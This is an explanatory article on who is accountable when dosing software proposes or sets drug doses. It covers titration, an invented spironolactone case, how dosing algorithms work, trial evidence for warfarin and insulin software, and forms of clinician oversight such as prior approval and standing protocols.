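# Clinician oversight of algorithm-adjusted drug dosing: who is accountable when software changes a prescription

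## How drug doses are adjusted and where software comes in

Titration means adjusting a drug's dose in steps. A physician starts a patient on a modest dose, waits some days or weeks, and then raises, lowers or keeps the dose based on symptoms and blood tests. Much of the treatment of high blood pressure, diabetes, heart failure and thyroid disease works this way. Physicians have traditionally chosen each new dose themselves, but dosing software, meaning any program that calculates or proposes a dose for a particular patient, can now work it out and leave the physician to sign the prescription. If the dose is wrong, the physician may have signed for it, but a company built the program and a hospital or clinic usually chose to install it. Who should answer for the harm depends a good deal on how dosing works and on what the physician's signature does.

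A shortage of clinicians drives some of the interest in this software. ARPA-H, the US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, says that relying on scarce specialist visits delays titration, and notes that nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist. The agency is paying companies to build AI for heart patients, so it has an interest in describing the problem this way. Still, a patient who stays for months on too little of a useful drug can come to harm even if no one has signed a mistaken order.

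### Why a dose changes after the first prescription

Every drug has a therapeutic window, the range of doses that works without causing serious side effects. The window is wide for most drugs. *Setting and Implementing Standards for Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs*, an interview with two US Food and Drug Administration officials, gives two examples of drugs with a narrow window: warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and levothyroxine, a synthetic thyroid hormone. A small difference in the dose or blood concentration of these drugs can make treatment fail or cause a life-threatening side effect, so clinicians monitor patients with laboratory tests and often change the dose by very small amounts.

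Some drugs outside that group also need close monitoring. One is spironolactone, a tablet for heart failure and high blood pressure whose dose is adjusted according to the patient's response. For high blood pressure, Pfizer's *Dosage and Administration* instructions for Aldactone, its brand of spironolactone, set the starting dose at 25 to 100 mg a day and allow the physician to adjust it at two-week intervals. Doses above 100 mg generally don't lower blood pressure further.

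Doses also depend on how well the kidneys and liver work, since these organs clear most drugs from the body. Digoxin, an older heart drug, leaves mainly through the kidneys. It accumulates in severe kidney disease, and *Renal function monitoring in heart failure*, a narrative review, warns of resulting toxicity and disturbed heart rhythm. For spironolactone in heart failure, Pfizer bases the starting dose on the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how much blood the kidneys filter each minute. Patients with an eGFR above 50 start on 25 mg daily, and physicians should consider 25 mg every other day for those between 30 and 50. Patients with cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver, who take spironolactone for fluid retention should start it in hospital and increase the dose slowly.

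The same drug also interacts with other substances. Pfizer's *Warnings and Precautions* list potassium supplements, potassium-containing salt substitutes and two families of blood pressure drugs, ACE inhibitors and angiotensin receptor blockers, all of which add to the drug's main danger. Another physician may have prescribed the blood pressure drug, and the salt substitute, bought at a supermarket, may not appear in any medical record.

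A dose that was right in January can be too high in June, even if nobody has changed it. Any dose calculation, whether by a person or a program, is only as reliable as the latest information about the patient.

Much of titration is already written down as rules, so it seems suited to software. According to the FDA officials, a drug's official labelling typically gives a starting dose, a method of titration where one applies, a range, a maximum and adjustments for particular groups of patients. But some of these rules give no numerical threshold for changing the dose. Under Pfizer's label, a heart failure patient who tolerates 25 mg of spironolactone may go up to 50 mg "as clinically indicated". A program can easily compare a potassium result with a threshold, but the label leaves the physician to decide whether the patient needs more of the drug.

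### Renewals, dose changes and new prescriptions

A signature on a prescription authorises a pharmacist to supply a named drug at a stated dose, schedule and quantity. A renewal extends that permission without changing the drug or dose. Changing the dose of the same drug usually requires a fresh prescription, because the old one covers only the old dose. In clinical terms, though, a prescription is new only if it starts a drug the patient was not taking.

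Utah has based a regulatory experiment on these distinctions. State and federal law do not ordinarily let AI programs handle prescriptions, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), and Utah waived its own requirements for a company called Doctronic. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. Doctronic's AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug or modify a treatment plan. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the system then checks Surescripts, an electronic prescription network, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a licensed clinician.

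Spironolactone was number 176 of the 192 entries on the agreement's drug list. Under those terms the AI could renew a patient's 25 mg tablets and could not raise the dose to 50 mg. (Utah has since dropped two drugs from the list, as HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported without naming them.)

The state's medical licensing board saw a less clear line between renewing a prescription and adjusting it. In a letter quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the board argued that renewals require "reassessment and clinical decision-making to safely adjust doses". State officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the AI must conduct a full medication assessment each time and pass complex cases to a physician. The board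 is right that renewals require clinical decisions. Renewing a dose means deciding that it should stay the same, which can be wrong for a patient whose kidneys have worsened since the last visit. But changing a dose also requires a reason for the change, a decision about its size, and a plan for checking its effect.

Clinicians named on prescriptions differ in how much they contribute to the decision. The Utah agreement shields a provider from certain licensing penalties if the provider has no direct contact with the patient and their only part in a renewal is "being the named prescriber". In October 2026 a second company, Nolla Health, began offering new prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels in Utah. Each carries a clinician's name although no person writes it, HealthDay reported. These are unusual arrangements under a waiver. The American Psychiatric Association's *AI Prescribing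 Blog* (2026) also includes under "AI prescribing" the other end of the range, where a program makes a recommendation and a physician reviews it before anything happens.

### The people in the chain

The prescriber, who decides on the prescription and signs it, is usually a physician, though US states also let some nurse practitioners and physician assistants prescribe. A pharmacist then checks the prescription and dispenses it, and can call the prescriber if something seems unusual. In the Utah pilot, Doctronic must label its AI renewals so that pharmacists can identify them, and a pharmacist can send any of them to a physician. Nurses give the drugs in hospital. Outside hospital, they often take patients' calls and tell them the new dose.

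The patient takes the tablets and is sometimes the only person who knows about a test at another clinic or a change of diet. The hospital or clinic buys the software and decides which records it connects to and how many proposed doses one physician must review in a day. The developer decides which facts the calculation uses, how old a test result may be, and what appears on the screen beside the dose.

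In ADVOCATE, ARPA-H's heart programme, separate organisations fill these last two roles. Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc are developing the AI, while Duke University and Kaiser Permanente lead the work of putting it into clinics. According to ARPA-H, Updoc's design includes a set of rules, written by clinicians, that checks every action the AI proposes against approved protocols. Some of the medical judgement in such a system therefore comes from clinicians who will never meet the patient or sign the prescription.

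### Alerts, dose proposals and devices that set the dose

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient. The familiar form is an alert. The physician enters a dose, such as 50 mg, and the program checks the order against the patient's other drugs and test results. It may display a warning, but it does not change the dose the physician chose.

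A dose proposal is a specific new dose that software calculates, using a simple table of rules or a statistical model, for a physician to sign, change or reject. One example is endo.digital, a program for people with diabetes who take insulin. According to a regulatory summary that Innolitics hosts, the algorithm's results go to the physician, who can approve, reject or change them before issuing the plan to the patient. The patient may not know how the dose was calculated. AccessGUDID's *Diary Mobile App*, a government device record, tells users only that their provider "may have been assisted" by the algorithm before approving the plan.

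A physician who approves software's proposed dose without reading it puts into effect a dose that no clinician has considered for that patient, whereas dismissing an alert unread keeps a dose that the physician has at least thought about.

Some devices change the dose themselves, without a clinician approving each change. Tidepool Loop, an app for type 1 diabetes, uses readings from a glucose sensor to automatically increase, decrease or suspend the background insulin from a pump, as the American College of Physicians' *FDA clears marketing of mobile app for automated insulin dosing* (2023) describes. The FDA has also cleared SmartAdjust, which automates insulin dosing for people with type 2 diabetes. Tidepool Loop is available only on prescription, so a clinician authorises the program, which then sets each dose. Insulin suits this arrangement because the sensor measures glucose continuously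 and the pump can correct an error soon after it happens. A heart failure tablet whose effect is checked by a blood test every few weeks lacks this rapid feedback.

MODI, an app the FDA cleared in September 2026, falls between software that proposes doses and devices that deliver them automatically. It sends new insulin doses directly to adults with type 2 diabetes who inject insulin, and no clinician has to approve each change, according to *FDA Clears DreaMed MODI* (Pennic, 2026), a trade report that largely follows the company's claims. The patient still gives the injection and could decline the new dose. ARPA-H's ADVOCATE programme is moving in the same direction with heart drugs. Its stated aim, according to ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE* description, is AI that can be trusted to adjust medications autonomously.

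### A constructed case: spironolactone, 25 mg to 50 mg

This patient is invented, but the pharmacology is real. A person with heart failure takes spironolactone 25 mg once a day. Dosing software uses a five-week-old potassium result of 4.6 mmol/L and proposes 50 mg. Another clinic measured the patient's potassium at 5.7 mmol/L the day before, but the software does not have that result. The physician signs the proposal in a batch of forty. The patient takes the higher dose and is soon in hospital with dangerously high potassium (hyperkalaemia).

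Spironolactone raises potassium by the same action that makes it useful. The hormone aldosterone acts on the last stretches of the kidney's filtering tubes, where it makes the body return sodium to the blood and release potassium into the urine. Spironolactone blocks aldosterone's receptor, according to *Finerenone*, a review of this family of drugs. This makes the body lose more sodium and water and keep more potassium, and it protects the heart from some of aldosterone's damaging effects. The effect persists after the patient stops the tablets because the body turns spironolactone, which has a half-life of about 1.4 hours, into canrenone, an active product with a half-life of roughly 14 to 24 hours, according to *Personalized Sequential Nephron Blockade for Diuretic Resistance in Acute Decompensated Heart Failure*.

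Potassium helps control the heart's electrical rhythm, and too much of it can cause fatal irregularities. The patient may feel nothing at first. An older label for generic spironolactone on NDCList lists muscle weakness, fatigue and a slow pulse among the warning signs, and advises blood tests because an ECG can miss mildly high potassium.

The danger is modest when patients are properly selected and monitored. In RALES, the trial that established spironolactone in severe heart failure, severe hyperkalaemia occurred in 14 patients (2%) on the drug and 10 (1%) on placebo, a difference that was not statistically significant, while deaths fell by 30%. But RALES excluded anyone who started with a potassium above 5.0. *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction* cites a US study in which prescriptions rose sevenfold after the trial's publication in 1999, and 31% of cases failed the trial's limits for potassium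 or for creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function. That figure does not count injuries, but it shows that physicians, with no software involved, gave the drug to people who would have been excluded from the trial.

The software in the case made no arithmetic error with the data it had. A potassium of 4.6 is below the 5.0 limit for starting the drug (the label uses mEq/L, which for potassium is the same as mmol/L), and 50 mg is the label's next step. The weak point was the potassium result, which was five weeks old. Pfizer asks for a potassium test within a week of starting or changing the dose and "regularly thereafter", but does not specify how long a result stays valid. The RALES investigators tested every four weeks for the first twelve weeks, according to label text at DrugCentral. Five weeks is therefore not a serious lapse, but a heart failure patient's kidneys can get worse in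 that time.

Yesterday's result would have reversed the decision. For a patient with hyperkalaemia on 25 mg a day, Pfizer gives 25 mg every other day as an option, and stopping the drug is another. The physician signed for 50 mg a day, four times the daily average of that reduced dose. A potassium result of 4.6 and a dose of 50 mg would not have looked wrong on a screen unless it also showed the test date and the physician asked whether there was a newer result. The patient could have told the physician that there was.

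Regulators are still considering gaps of this kind. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) examined whether the Doctronic pilot should depend on access to the health record that a patient's regular provider keeps.

The patient's potassium had already reached 5.7 on the old dose and might have kept rising even if the physician had signed nothing, which will matter to any lawyer who takes up the case. Doubling the dose very probably made things worse, but it is harder to say how much it contributed to the admission.

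## Dosing software in use and the trials behind it

The program in the spironolactone case compared an old potassium result with a threshold. Other dosing software works differently, and a physician who signs its proposals needs some idea of the method, because each method fails in its own way. Developers use five main methods, ranging from tables of thresholds to language models, and several have done well in randomised trials. Nearly all of those trials compared a program's doses with a clinician's, so they did not measure how much a clinician adds by checking the program.

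### Fixed titration rules

The simplest dosing software applies a table of thresholds. *Review of mobile applications for optimizing the follow-up care of patients* describes a table that patients at Singapore General Hospital used to adjust their own long-acting insulin. They started on 10 units at bedtime, measured their fasting blood sugar every day and reconsidered the dose every three days. They added 4 units if their average was above 180 mg/dL, added 2 if it was between 126 and 180, and subtracted 4 if it was below 72. They stopped increasing the dose when their blood sugar reached the target range of 72 to 126 or the dose reached 0.6 units per kilogram of body weight. An app calculated the dose for patients who entered their readings.

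For example, a person who weighs 70 kg and takes 20 units might have readings of 170, 190 and 195. The average is 185, so the next dose is 24 units, below the ceiling of 42.

A physician can check that sum in seconds, or can approve the table once and leave an app to apply it. Glooko, a diabetes software company, designed its titration tool to work the second way. The physician sets up a treatment plan in advance, and the app tells the patient each day how much insulin to take, according to MobiHealthNews' *Glooko receives FDA clearance for mobile insulin titration tool*. Under this design, the physician authorises a rule and sees the individual doses later or not at all.

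Only facts included in the table can change the dose. If the three readings average 185, a patient with a stomach bug who has barely eaten since yesterday gets the same 4 extra units as a healthy one.

### Pharmacokinetic models and a vancomycin dose

A pharmacokinetic model uses a few equations to describe how the body absorbs, distributes and removes a drug. The most important quantity in them is usually clearance, the volume of blood that the body clears of the drug in an hour. The software starts with the clearance typical of patients with the same weight, age and kidney function, then revises that estimate when the laboratory measures the drug in this patient's blood. It usually does this with Bayes' theorem, which weighs the typical value against the measurement according to how reliable each one is.

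Researchers have tested dosing software since at least the 1980s. *Computerized advice on drug dosage to improve prescribing practice* (Gillaizeau, Chan and colleagues, 2013), a review of 42 trials, includes a 1989 trial of a Bayesian model for theophylline, an asthma drug, and a 1990 trial of one for aminoglycosides, antibiotics that can damage the kidneys.

Vancomycin, an antibiotic for serious infections, makes a convenient worked example. Hospitals usually aim for a daily exposure of 400 to 600 mg·h/L. Exposure here means the concentration in the blood added up over 24 hours, and for a patient on a steady dose it comes from one division:

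daily exposure = daily dose ÷ clearance

A patient who receives 2,000 mg a day and has a clearance of 4 L/h has an exposure of 500, in the middle of the target range. If the patient's kidneys deteriorate and clearance falls to 2.5 L/h, the same dose gives an exposure of 800.

Now suppose the software estimated clearance from a kidney test on Monday, clearance fell on Tuesday, and no newer result has reached the program by Wednesday. The software still uses 4 L/h, so it proposes another 2,000 mg and shows a predicted exposure of 500, while the patient's actual exposure is heading toward 800. With the correct clearance, it would have proposed 1,250 mg. The error can also grow, because high vancomycin exposure can injure the kidneys, and injured kidneys clear less vancomycin.

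A blood level would reveal the problem, but slowly. In an adult with a volume of distribution of 50 litres, a clearance of 2.5 L/h means a half-life of about 14 hours, so the concentration takes two to three days to level off. A sample from the first day shows only part of the rise.

The Bayesian step also limits how far a single blood level can move the estimate. Suppose the typical clearance is 4 L/h ± 30%, and the patient's blood level suggests 2.5 L/h ± 20% (both margins are invented for the example). Weighting each value by its precision on a logarithmic scale gives about 2.9 L/h. To reach an exposure of 500, the program would propose roughly 1,450 mg. If the patient's real clearance is 2.5 L/h, that dose would produce an exposure of 580, just inside the target. The same weighting protects a patient when a nurse draws the sample at the wrong time or the laboratory mixes up two tubes.

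To judge a recommendation of "2,000 mg, predicted exposure 500", a physician needs the date of the kidney test, and preferably some sign of whether the patient has been passing less urine since then. A physician who sees only the two numbers has no reason to object, and redoing the division won't help because it is correct.

### Feedback controllers

A feedback controller uses the measured effect of one dose to set the next. European researchers tested one called eMPC on hospital patients who needed insulin by drip, many of them in intensive care. As Gillaizeau and colleagues describe it, the program predicts a patient's glucose from the current glucose level, the insulin dose, the carbohydrate in feeds and a model of how the body handles glucose. It then sets an infusion rate and a time for the next blood sample. The program uses the new sample to correct its prediction, and repeats the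 cycle.

EndoTool, which Glooko sells to US hospitals, is similar. It updates a model of each patient with every glucose reading and accounts for kidney function, according to Pennic (2026) in *Glooko Launches EndoTool IV Cloud*. The SmartAdjust technology that the FDA cleared for type 2 diabetes goes further and delivers the insulin itself.

Frequent measurement lets this method correct errors, but only those that appear in the measurements. If a sensor reads 40 mg/dL too high, the controller will give insulin to match the false reading, and each later reading will make that dose seem correct.

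### Policies learned from records

Some developers have a program work out the dosing rule from data, often by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a score. The resulting rule, called a policy, assigns a dose to every state a patient might be in. A state could include the last day's glucose readings, the current insulin dose, body weight and kidney function.

Trial and error on real patients would be dangerous, so developers first use hospital records to build a simulated patient whose glucose responds to insulin roughly as real patients' did. The program tries a dose on the simulated patient and receives a score, perhaps a point for each reading in the target range and a heavy penalty for a low one. After many attempts, it settles on the doses that score best. *Artificial intelligence in glycemic management for diabetes* describes one such system for insulin injections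 in type 2 diabetes, which its developers say outperformed other models and standard clinical methods.

Physicians did not assign the doses in these records at random. They gave more insulin to patients who were already doing badly, so a careless analysis will attribute the effects of the illness to the insulin. The records also contain few examples of doses that sensible physicians avoided, which makes the simulated patient least reliable where a mistake would be most dangerous.

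The score contains a medical judgement, because someone decided how many hours of good glucose control are worth one episode of low blood sugar. A different number would have produced more cautious or more aggressive doses. The physician at the bedside rarely sees that number. The physician also has no table to check, as there is with a fixed rule, and can only judge whether the dose looks reasonable.

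### Language models confined by written rules

A language model, the technology behind chatbots, can collect information from patients in conversation about how they are doing, which the other methods cannot do. The model extracts a few facts from the conversation and the patient's notes, then proposes an action. Developers who want to use one for dosing generally add a separate, conventional program that checks the proposal against written rules. For spironolactone, these might require a potassium result below 5.0 from the past week and a dose no higher than the label's maximum. If the proposal fails any check, the case goes to a clinician. Updoc's design for ARPA-H's heart programme includes this kind of rule checking.

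The rules can check a dose only against the facts the model passes to them. A patient might mention, while talking about her holiday, that another clinic found her potassium "up a bit". If the model leaves this out of its summary, the dose can pass every rule and still be wrong.

Language models can make plain errors about doses when they are not constrained by a clinician's rules. Hughes (2026), in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*, reported in October on research from Doximity, a clinical AI company, in which general-purpose models made many dosing errors and Doximity's new dose-checking tool did better. Doximity was promoting the tool at the time, so researchers with no commercial interest in the result need to repeat the work. The findings about general-purpose models also may not apply to an agent whose every proposal must pass a clinician's rules.

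### Warfarin, where the trials counted clots and bleeds

Dosing software for warfarin has some of the best evidence. Too little warfarin allows clots, and too much causes bleeding. Clinics track the drug's effect with the international normalised ratio (INR), which rises as the blood takes longer to clot. Many patients have a target INR between 2 and 3.

In *Multicenter randomized study of computerized anticoagulant dosage* (Poller, 1998), five European centres randomly assigned 285 patients to have their doses set by a computer program or by experienced staff. Patients in the computer group spent 63.3% of days in their target range, compared with 53.2% in the staff group. The difference was clearest in patients who were already stable.

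In the first few weeks of the trial, staff did not trust the program and made many of the dosing decisions themselves, according to *Computers beat out staff*, a news report on the trial. After that they stopped intervening and used the computer's doses. The 63.3% therefore covers a period when clinicians corrected the program freely and a longer one when they hardly did. Comparing INR control before and after staff stopped intervening would give a rough idea of how their corrections affected it, although patients who had just begun treatment would complicate the comparison.

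Patients care about strokes and bleeds more than about INR, a laboratory value. But the early case for warfarin programs rested on time in the target INR range and not on clinical safety, as Poller, Keown and colleagues acknowledged in *A multicentre randomised assessment of the DAWN AC*. In 2008, Poller, Keown and colleagues published a far larger trial, *An international multicenter randomized study of computer-assisted oral anticoagulant dosage*. It compared two commercial programs with experienced staff among 13,219 patients at 32 centres in 13 countries, and also counted clinical events over 18,617 patient-years.

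Patients on computer-assisted doses had fewer events overall, but the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.1). The 3,209 patients with clots in the deep veins or lungs had 37 fewer events, a 24% reduction that is unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.001). This subgroup result deserves some suspicion because the trial as a whole did not show a clear benefit. Still, the programs appear to have been at least as safe as experienced staff, and the trial was large enough to make that finding informative.

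All 32 centres had an established interest in anticoagulation, so their staff were well placed to notice a strange dose. The trial compared only staff dosing and computer-assisted dosing, so it could not separate the effect of the programs from that of the people who approved their doses.

The 2013 review by Gillaizeau and colleagues covers warfarin and other drugs. Across the anticoagulant trials, computerised advice cut the rate of clots by about a third (rate ratio 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.94). Bleeding fell by less, and the confidence interval (0.60 to 1.08) includes no effect. For aminoglycosides, about 600 patients in every 1,000 had an adequate blood level after two days with computerised advice, compared with 135 under routine care, but that estimate comes from two trials with 72 patients between them. Kidney damage also seemed less common, but the difference was uncertain.

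Software advice on insulin kept patients in the target glucose range for longer. The reviewers found no evidence that it changed how often patients had low blood sugar, or that computerised advice in general changed mortality. They judged the trials to be of low quality and warned that results varied considerably between them. Laboratory values respond within days and differ in nearly every patient, so a small trial can detect a change in them. Deaths and serious bleeds are rare, so a trial may need thousands of patients to detect a difference.

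### Insulin in hospital

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed recent trial of physician-approved doses, which enrolled 149 adults with type 2 diabetes on endocrinology wards at three hospitals in China. For half of them, an algorithm trained on health records calculated the next 24 hours of insulin, and physicians reviewed and confirmed the doses on their morning rounds. Senior endocrinologists with more than ten years' experience chose the doses for the others. The comparison lasted five days.

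The main outcome was time in range, the share of the day a patient's glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. It averaged 76.4% with the algorithm and 73.6% with the senior physicians. The investigators had decided beforehand to call the algorithm "noninferior" if they could rule out a shortfall of more than 6 percentage points. The difference was 2.7 points in the algorithm's favour, with an interval from 2.7 points worse to 8.0 points better, so the algorithm was noninferior but was not shown to be superior.

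No patient in either group had severe low blood sugar. This offers limited reassurance because, by a standard rule of thumb, an event that does not occur in 75 patients could still have a true rate as high as about 4%. The trial also excluded people with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, in whom insulin dosing is harder.

Physicians adopted 752 of the algorithm's 760 recommendations, or 98.9%. Ying and colleagues present this as a sign that physicians accepted the tool, and ten physicians who used it rated its safety 4.4 out of 5. The doses may well have been good, but the adoption rate doesn't show whether physicians checked them carefully or approved whatever appeared on the screen. The eight departures were too few to show whether the physicians' changes helped.

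The earlier eMPC hospital trials in the Cochrane review were smaller, with 34 to 60 patients each, and in two of them nurses used the program's advice. For EndoTool, Pennic reports that Glooko cites a severe low blood sugar rate of 0.0013% among patients with badly impaired kidneys, without a comparison group. If that were a percentage of patients, Glooko would have needed about 77,000 of them to see a single event. It is more likely a percentage of individual glucose readings, which makes the figure much less impressive than it looks.

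### Insulin at home

Outside hospital, responsibility is divided less clearly between physician and patient, because patients inject their own insulin and can ignore advice. Advisor Pro, from the Israeli company DreaMed Diabetes, analyses records from a glucose sensor and an insulin pump and suggests new pump settings, and a physician approves, rejects or changes each suggestion before updating the patient's plan, according to Innolitics' *DreaMed Advisor Pro*.

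Nimri and colleagues (2020) compared the automated system with physicians in people aged 10 to 21 with type 1 diabetes. *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes* gives the trial size as 108 participants, 54 in each arm, while *Utility and precision evidence of technology* gives 122. Both reviews report that, over six months, time in range with the software was not inferior to what physicians achieved by adjusting insulin intensively. The first review also reports fewer severe adverse events in the software arm and criticises the developers for not fully disclosing the algorithm.

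That trial compared the software with attentive physicians, which is a demanding standard. Outside a trial, a teenager with diabetes may wait months for an appointment, so software that only matches those physicians could still be a large improvement. The same applies to the Chinese hospital trial, because few wards could offer every patient a senior endocrinologist.

Not every system has helped. *Utility and precision evidence of technology* also covers a three-month trial of dosing advice in 80 people who injected insulin for type 1 diabetes, which found no significant gain in time in range. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports a crossover trial of ABC4D, a program that adapts mealtime doses by looking for similar past cases. Among the 33 people analyzed, it did no better than an ordinary dose calculator.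 Patients accepted 78.7% of ABC4D's meal doses and 93.5% of the ordinary calculator's, and they cut ABC4D's doses by more. They may have distrusted a good program or sensibly corrected a mediocre one, and the acceptance figures are consistent with either explanation.

*A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses*, published in 2025, reports a trial with a better outcome. The trial enrolled 84 adults with poorly controlled type 1 diabetes, all of whom wore glucose sensors. Half used an app that recommended new long-acting and mealtime doses every week, and the other half used an ordinary calculator. After 12 weeks, HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over two or three months, had fallen from 8.6% in both groups to 8.1% with the app and 8.5% without it. The estimated benefit was 0.40 percentage points, with a wide interval of 0.05 to 0.75. No one had a severe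 episode of low blood sugar or a diabetic emergency, but the trial was too small and short to show much about the risk of either.

The best-known system for type 2 diabetes is d-Nav, from the US company Hygieia. The patient carries a handheld device that measures glucose before each injection and recommends a dose. *Insulin therapy for type 2 diabetes* describes the service that supports the device, which has its own clinicians. Because the device sends its recommendations directly to the patient, the clinicians supervise the treatment without having to sign off on each injection.

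Bergenstal and colleagues (2019) tested d-Nav in a multicentre randomised trial. According to Ying and colleagues' summary, health professionals with d-Nav achieved better glucose control than health professionals alone. This is again a laboratory outcome, but the design is unusually helpful because both arms included clinicians, so the difference estimates what the software adds to clinicians. The trial does not show what clinicians add to the software, which a prescriber who signs dose proposals would want to know.

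Nayak and colleagues (2023) came closer to removing the clinician in a randomised trial of a voice-based assistant for adults with type 2 diabetes. *Artificial intelligence in glycemic management for diabetes* describes the assistant as managing long-acting insulin autonomously. Patients talked to the assistant, and it titrated their insulin, which a clinic would otherwise have done over several visits.

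SmartAdjust reached the US market with evidence from a before-and-after study. Participants had better blood sugar control than before they joined, and the FDA noted no serious adverse events related to the technology. This design is weaker than a randomised trial because people often take better care of themselves once they are in a study.

### MODI and doses without a signature

DreaMed's newer product, MODI, does not require the physician approval that Advisor Pro does. The September 2026 clearance covers patients on long-acting insulin, with or without rapid-acting insulin at meals, and the app uses continuous glucose readings and the patient's insulin data. DreaMed Diabetes' *DreaMed Receives FDA Clearance for MODI* (2026) says providers don't have to configure the starting insulin settings. With Glooko's titration tool, the physician still sets up the plan. MODI is a prescription product,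 Pennic notes, so a clinician still decides which patients should have it.

The company's statement that the clearance opens a "major new category in insulin care" is generous, because Hygieia made a similar claim in February 2019, when the FDA cleared a phone app for d-Nav. *FDA Clears Phone App for d-Nav Insulin Guidance Service* (Caffrey, 2019) reported that Hygieia called the app the first able to titrate doses for all types of insulin regimen and send them straight to the patient. MODI can claim to be first only in using continuous glucose data for people on either kind of injection regimen.

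DreaMed Diabetes gives no trial results in its announcement. The FDA cleared MODI through its 510(k) route, which requires a maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The Nimri trial is weak evidence for MODI because it tested a different product in young people with type 1 diabetes. MODI's users are adults with a different disease, many of them elderly and on several other drugs, and they inject insulin by hand. A pump records exactly what it delivers, but someone injecting by hand can forget a dose or take it twice.

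DreaMed has a reasonable argument for leaving the physician out. The company points out that many people who inject insulin go months between adjustments, and that most of those in the United States have glucose above the recommended target. If a physician had to approve each change, many would wait in an inbox. Whether patients are better off with the faster system depends on how often a physician would have stopped a harmful dose, and the trials so far provide very little evidence on that.

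### How much the physician's review added

To measure the value of physician review, researchers would have to give every patient the same software and randomize whose doses a physician checks. None of the trials above did this. In the Chinese hospital trial, physicians reviewed all of the algorithm's doses, so there is no way to know how patients would have fared without review. MODI and Advisor Pro come from the same company and differ in whether a physician reviews the doses, but they treat different patients, so their results can't be compared directly.

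Some older trials excluded the most useful cases, those in which clinicians departed from the software's dose. In the 1990 aminoglycoside trial, the computer arm began with 110 patients, but the investigators left 35 out of the analysis because, according to Gillaizeau and colleagues, physicians had not always followed the recommendations. The published comparison therefore describes what happens when the physician agrees with the software. Another small aminoglycoside trial dropped 4 of its 32 patients because someone had changed the dose on clinical grounds before the fourth dose. Without those patients, the analysis cannot show whether the clinicians who made the changes caught a danger that the model missed or replaced a good dose with a worse one.

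The trials also gave the software better information than it will often get in practice. In the Chinese hospitals, glucose meters sent readings to the record system automatically, and the algorithm read the patient's information in real time. The spironolactone program did not have a similar supply of recent results. A trial in which all the data arrive on time can show that a dosing method works, but not whether a physician would notice a missing result.

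Workload also differed. Endocrinologists on a ward round see the patient, the chart and the proposed dose together, and they work with insulin every day. A primary care physician with forty proposals to sign before lunch has far less information for judging each one. Most of this evidence also concerns insulin, warfarin and antibiotics, whose effects a laboratory can measure quickly. It is a weak basis for predicting how well software will dose heart failure tablets, where a wrong dose may go unnoticed for weeks.

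Researchers can plant wrong doses to see whether physicians catch them, and experiments on automation bias have used wrong advice in this way. Ordinary trials include only the dangerous proposals that the software happens to make. If one proposal in 500 were dangerous, the 760 proposals in the Chinese trial would probably have included one or two, too few to measure how reliably physicians catch them. The 2008 warfarin trial had 193,424 INR tests in its computer arm. If each test led to a dose, the same error rate would have produced almost 400 dangerous proposals, enough to measure how often the staff stopped them.

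## Forms of physician supervision and the programmes testing them

Staff in the 2008 warfarin trial could stop a bad dose before the patient took it. In other arrangements, a clinician reviews the dose only after the patient has started taking it, or a second program does most of the reviewing. All of these can be called clinical oversight, but they differ greatly in what the physician can still prevent.

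### Who sees the dose, and when

Prior approval gives the physician the most control. No change takes effect until a clinician has signed it, so refusing a bad dose only causes the patient a delay. In the spironolactone case, a physician who asked about newer tests and learned of the potassium of 5.7 could have rejected the 50 mg dose before the patient took it. However, good changes are also delayed while they wait for approval.

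Under a standing protocol, a physician or hospital committee approves a rule with limits in advance, and a nurse, pharmacist or program then applies it to each patient without asking again. A protocol for spironolactone might permit 50 mg if the patient's potassium is below 5.0 and the result is no more than a week old, and send every other case to the physician. The increase in the constructed case would have gone to the physician, because the potassium result was five weeks old. If the people who wrote the protocol had forgotten to limit the age of the result, the dose would have gone up without any physician looking at it.

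Under retrospective review, a clinician checks every change after it has taken effect, so how well the review protects patients depends on how soon it happens. A physician who reviews changes the next morning can telephone a patient who has taken a single 50 mg tablet, but if the review happens only on Fridays, the patient may already be in hospital. The delay matters less for a drug such as levothyroxine, whose effects build up over weeks.

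Sampled review means a clinician checks only some of the dose changes. A random 10% sample will probably miss any single dangerous dose, but it is much better at finding a repeated fault. If the program makes the same mistake in 50 patients, the sample has a better than 99% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling therefore protects future patients more than the one who has just received the wrong dose.

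The physician has least control when a second program monitors the dosing software. This program checks the doses the first one has calculated and flags cases for a person to review. Unlike a review of sampled doses, it can check every dose before it takes effect, but the physician never learns about the mistakes that both programs miss.

Giving the physician less control doesn't always make the patient less safe. In the constructed case, a protocol that rejected old potassium results would have protected the patient better than the physician's signature did.

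### Nurses and pharmacists who already change doses

Hospitals used standing protocols long before anyone proposed having AI follow them. In intensive care, a nurse typically measures blood glucose every hour or two in a patient on an insulin drip, finds the new rate in a physician-approved table, and resets the pump. If the glucose is very low or falling fast, the nurse calls a physician. Outside intensive care, many US pharmacists adjust warfarin and other drugs under a collaborative practice agreement, a written arrangement with a physician that sets out which drugs the pharmacist may change and within what limits. State law governs these agreements, and the terms vary.

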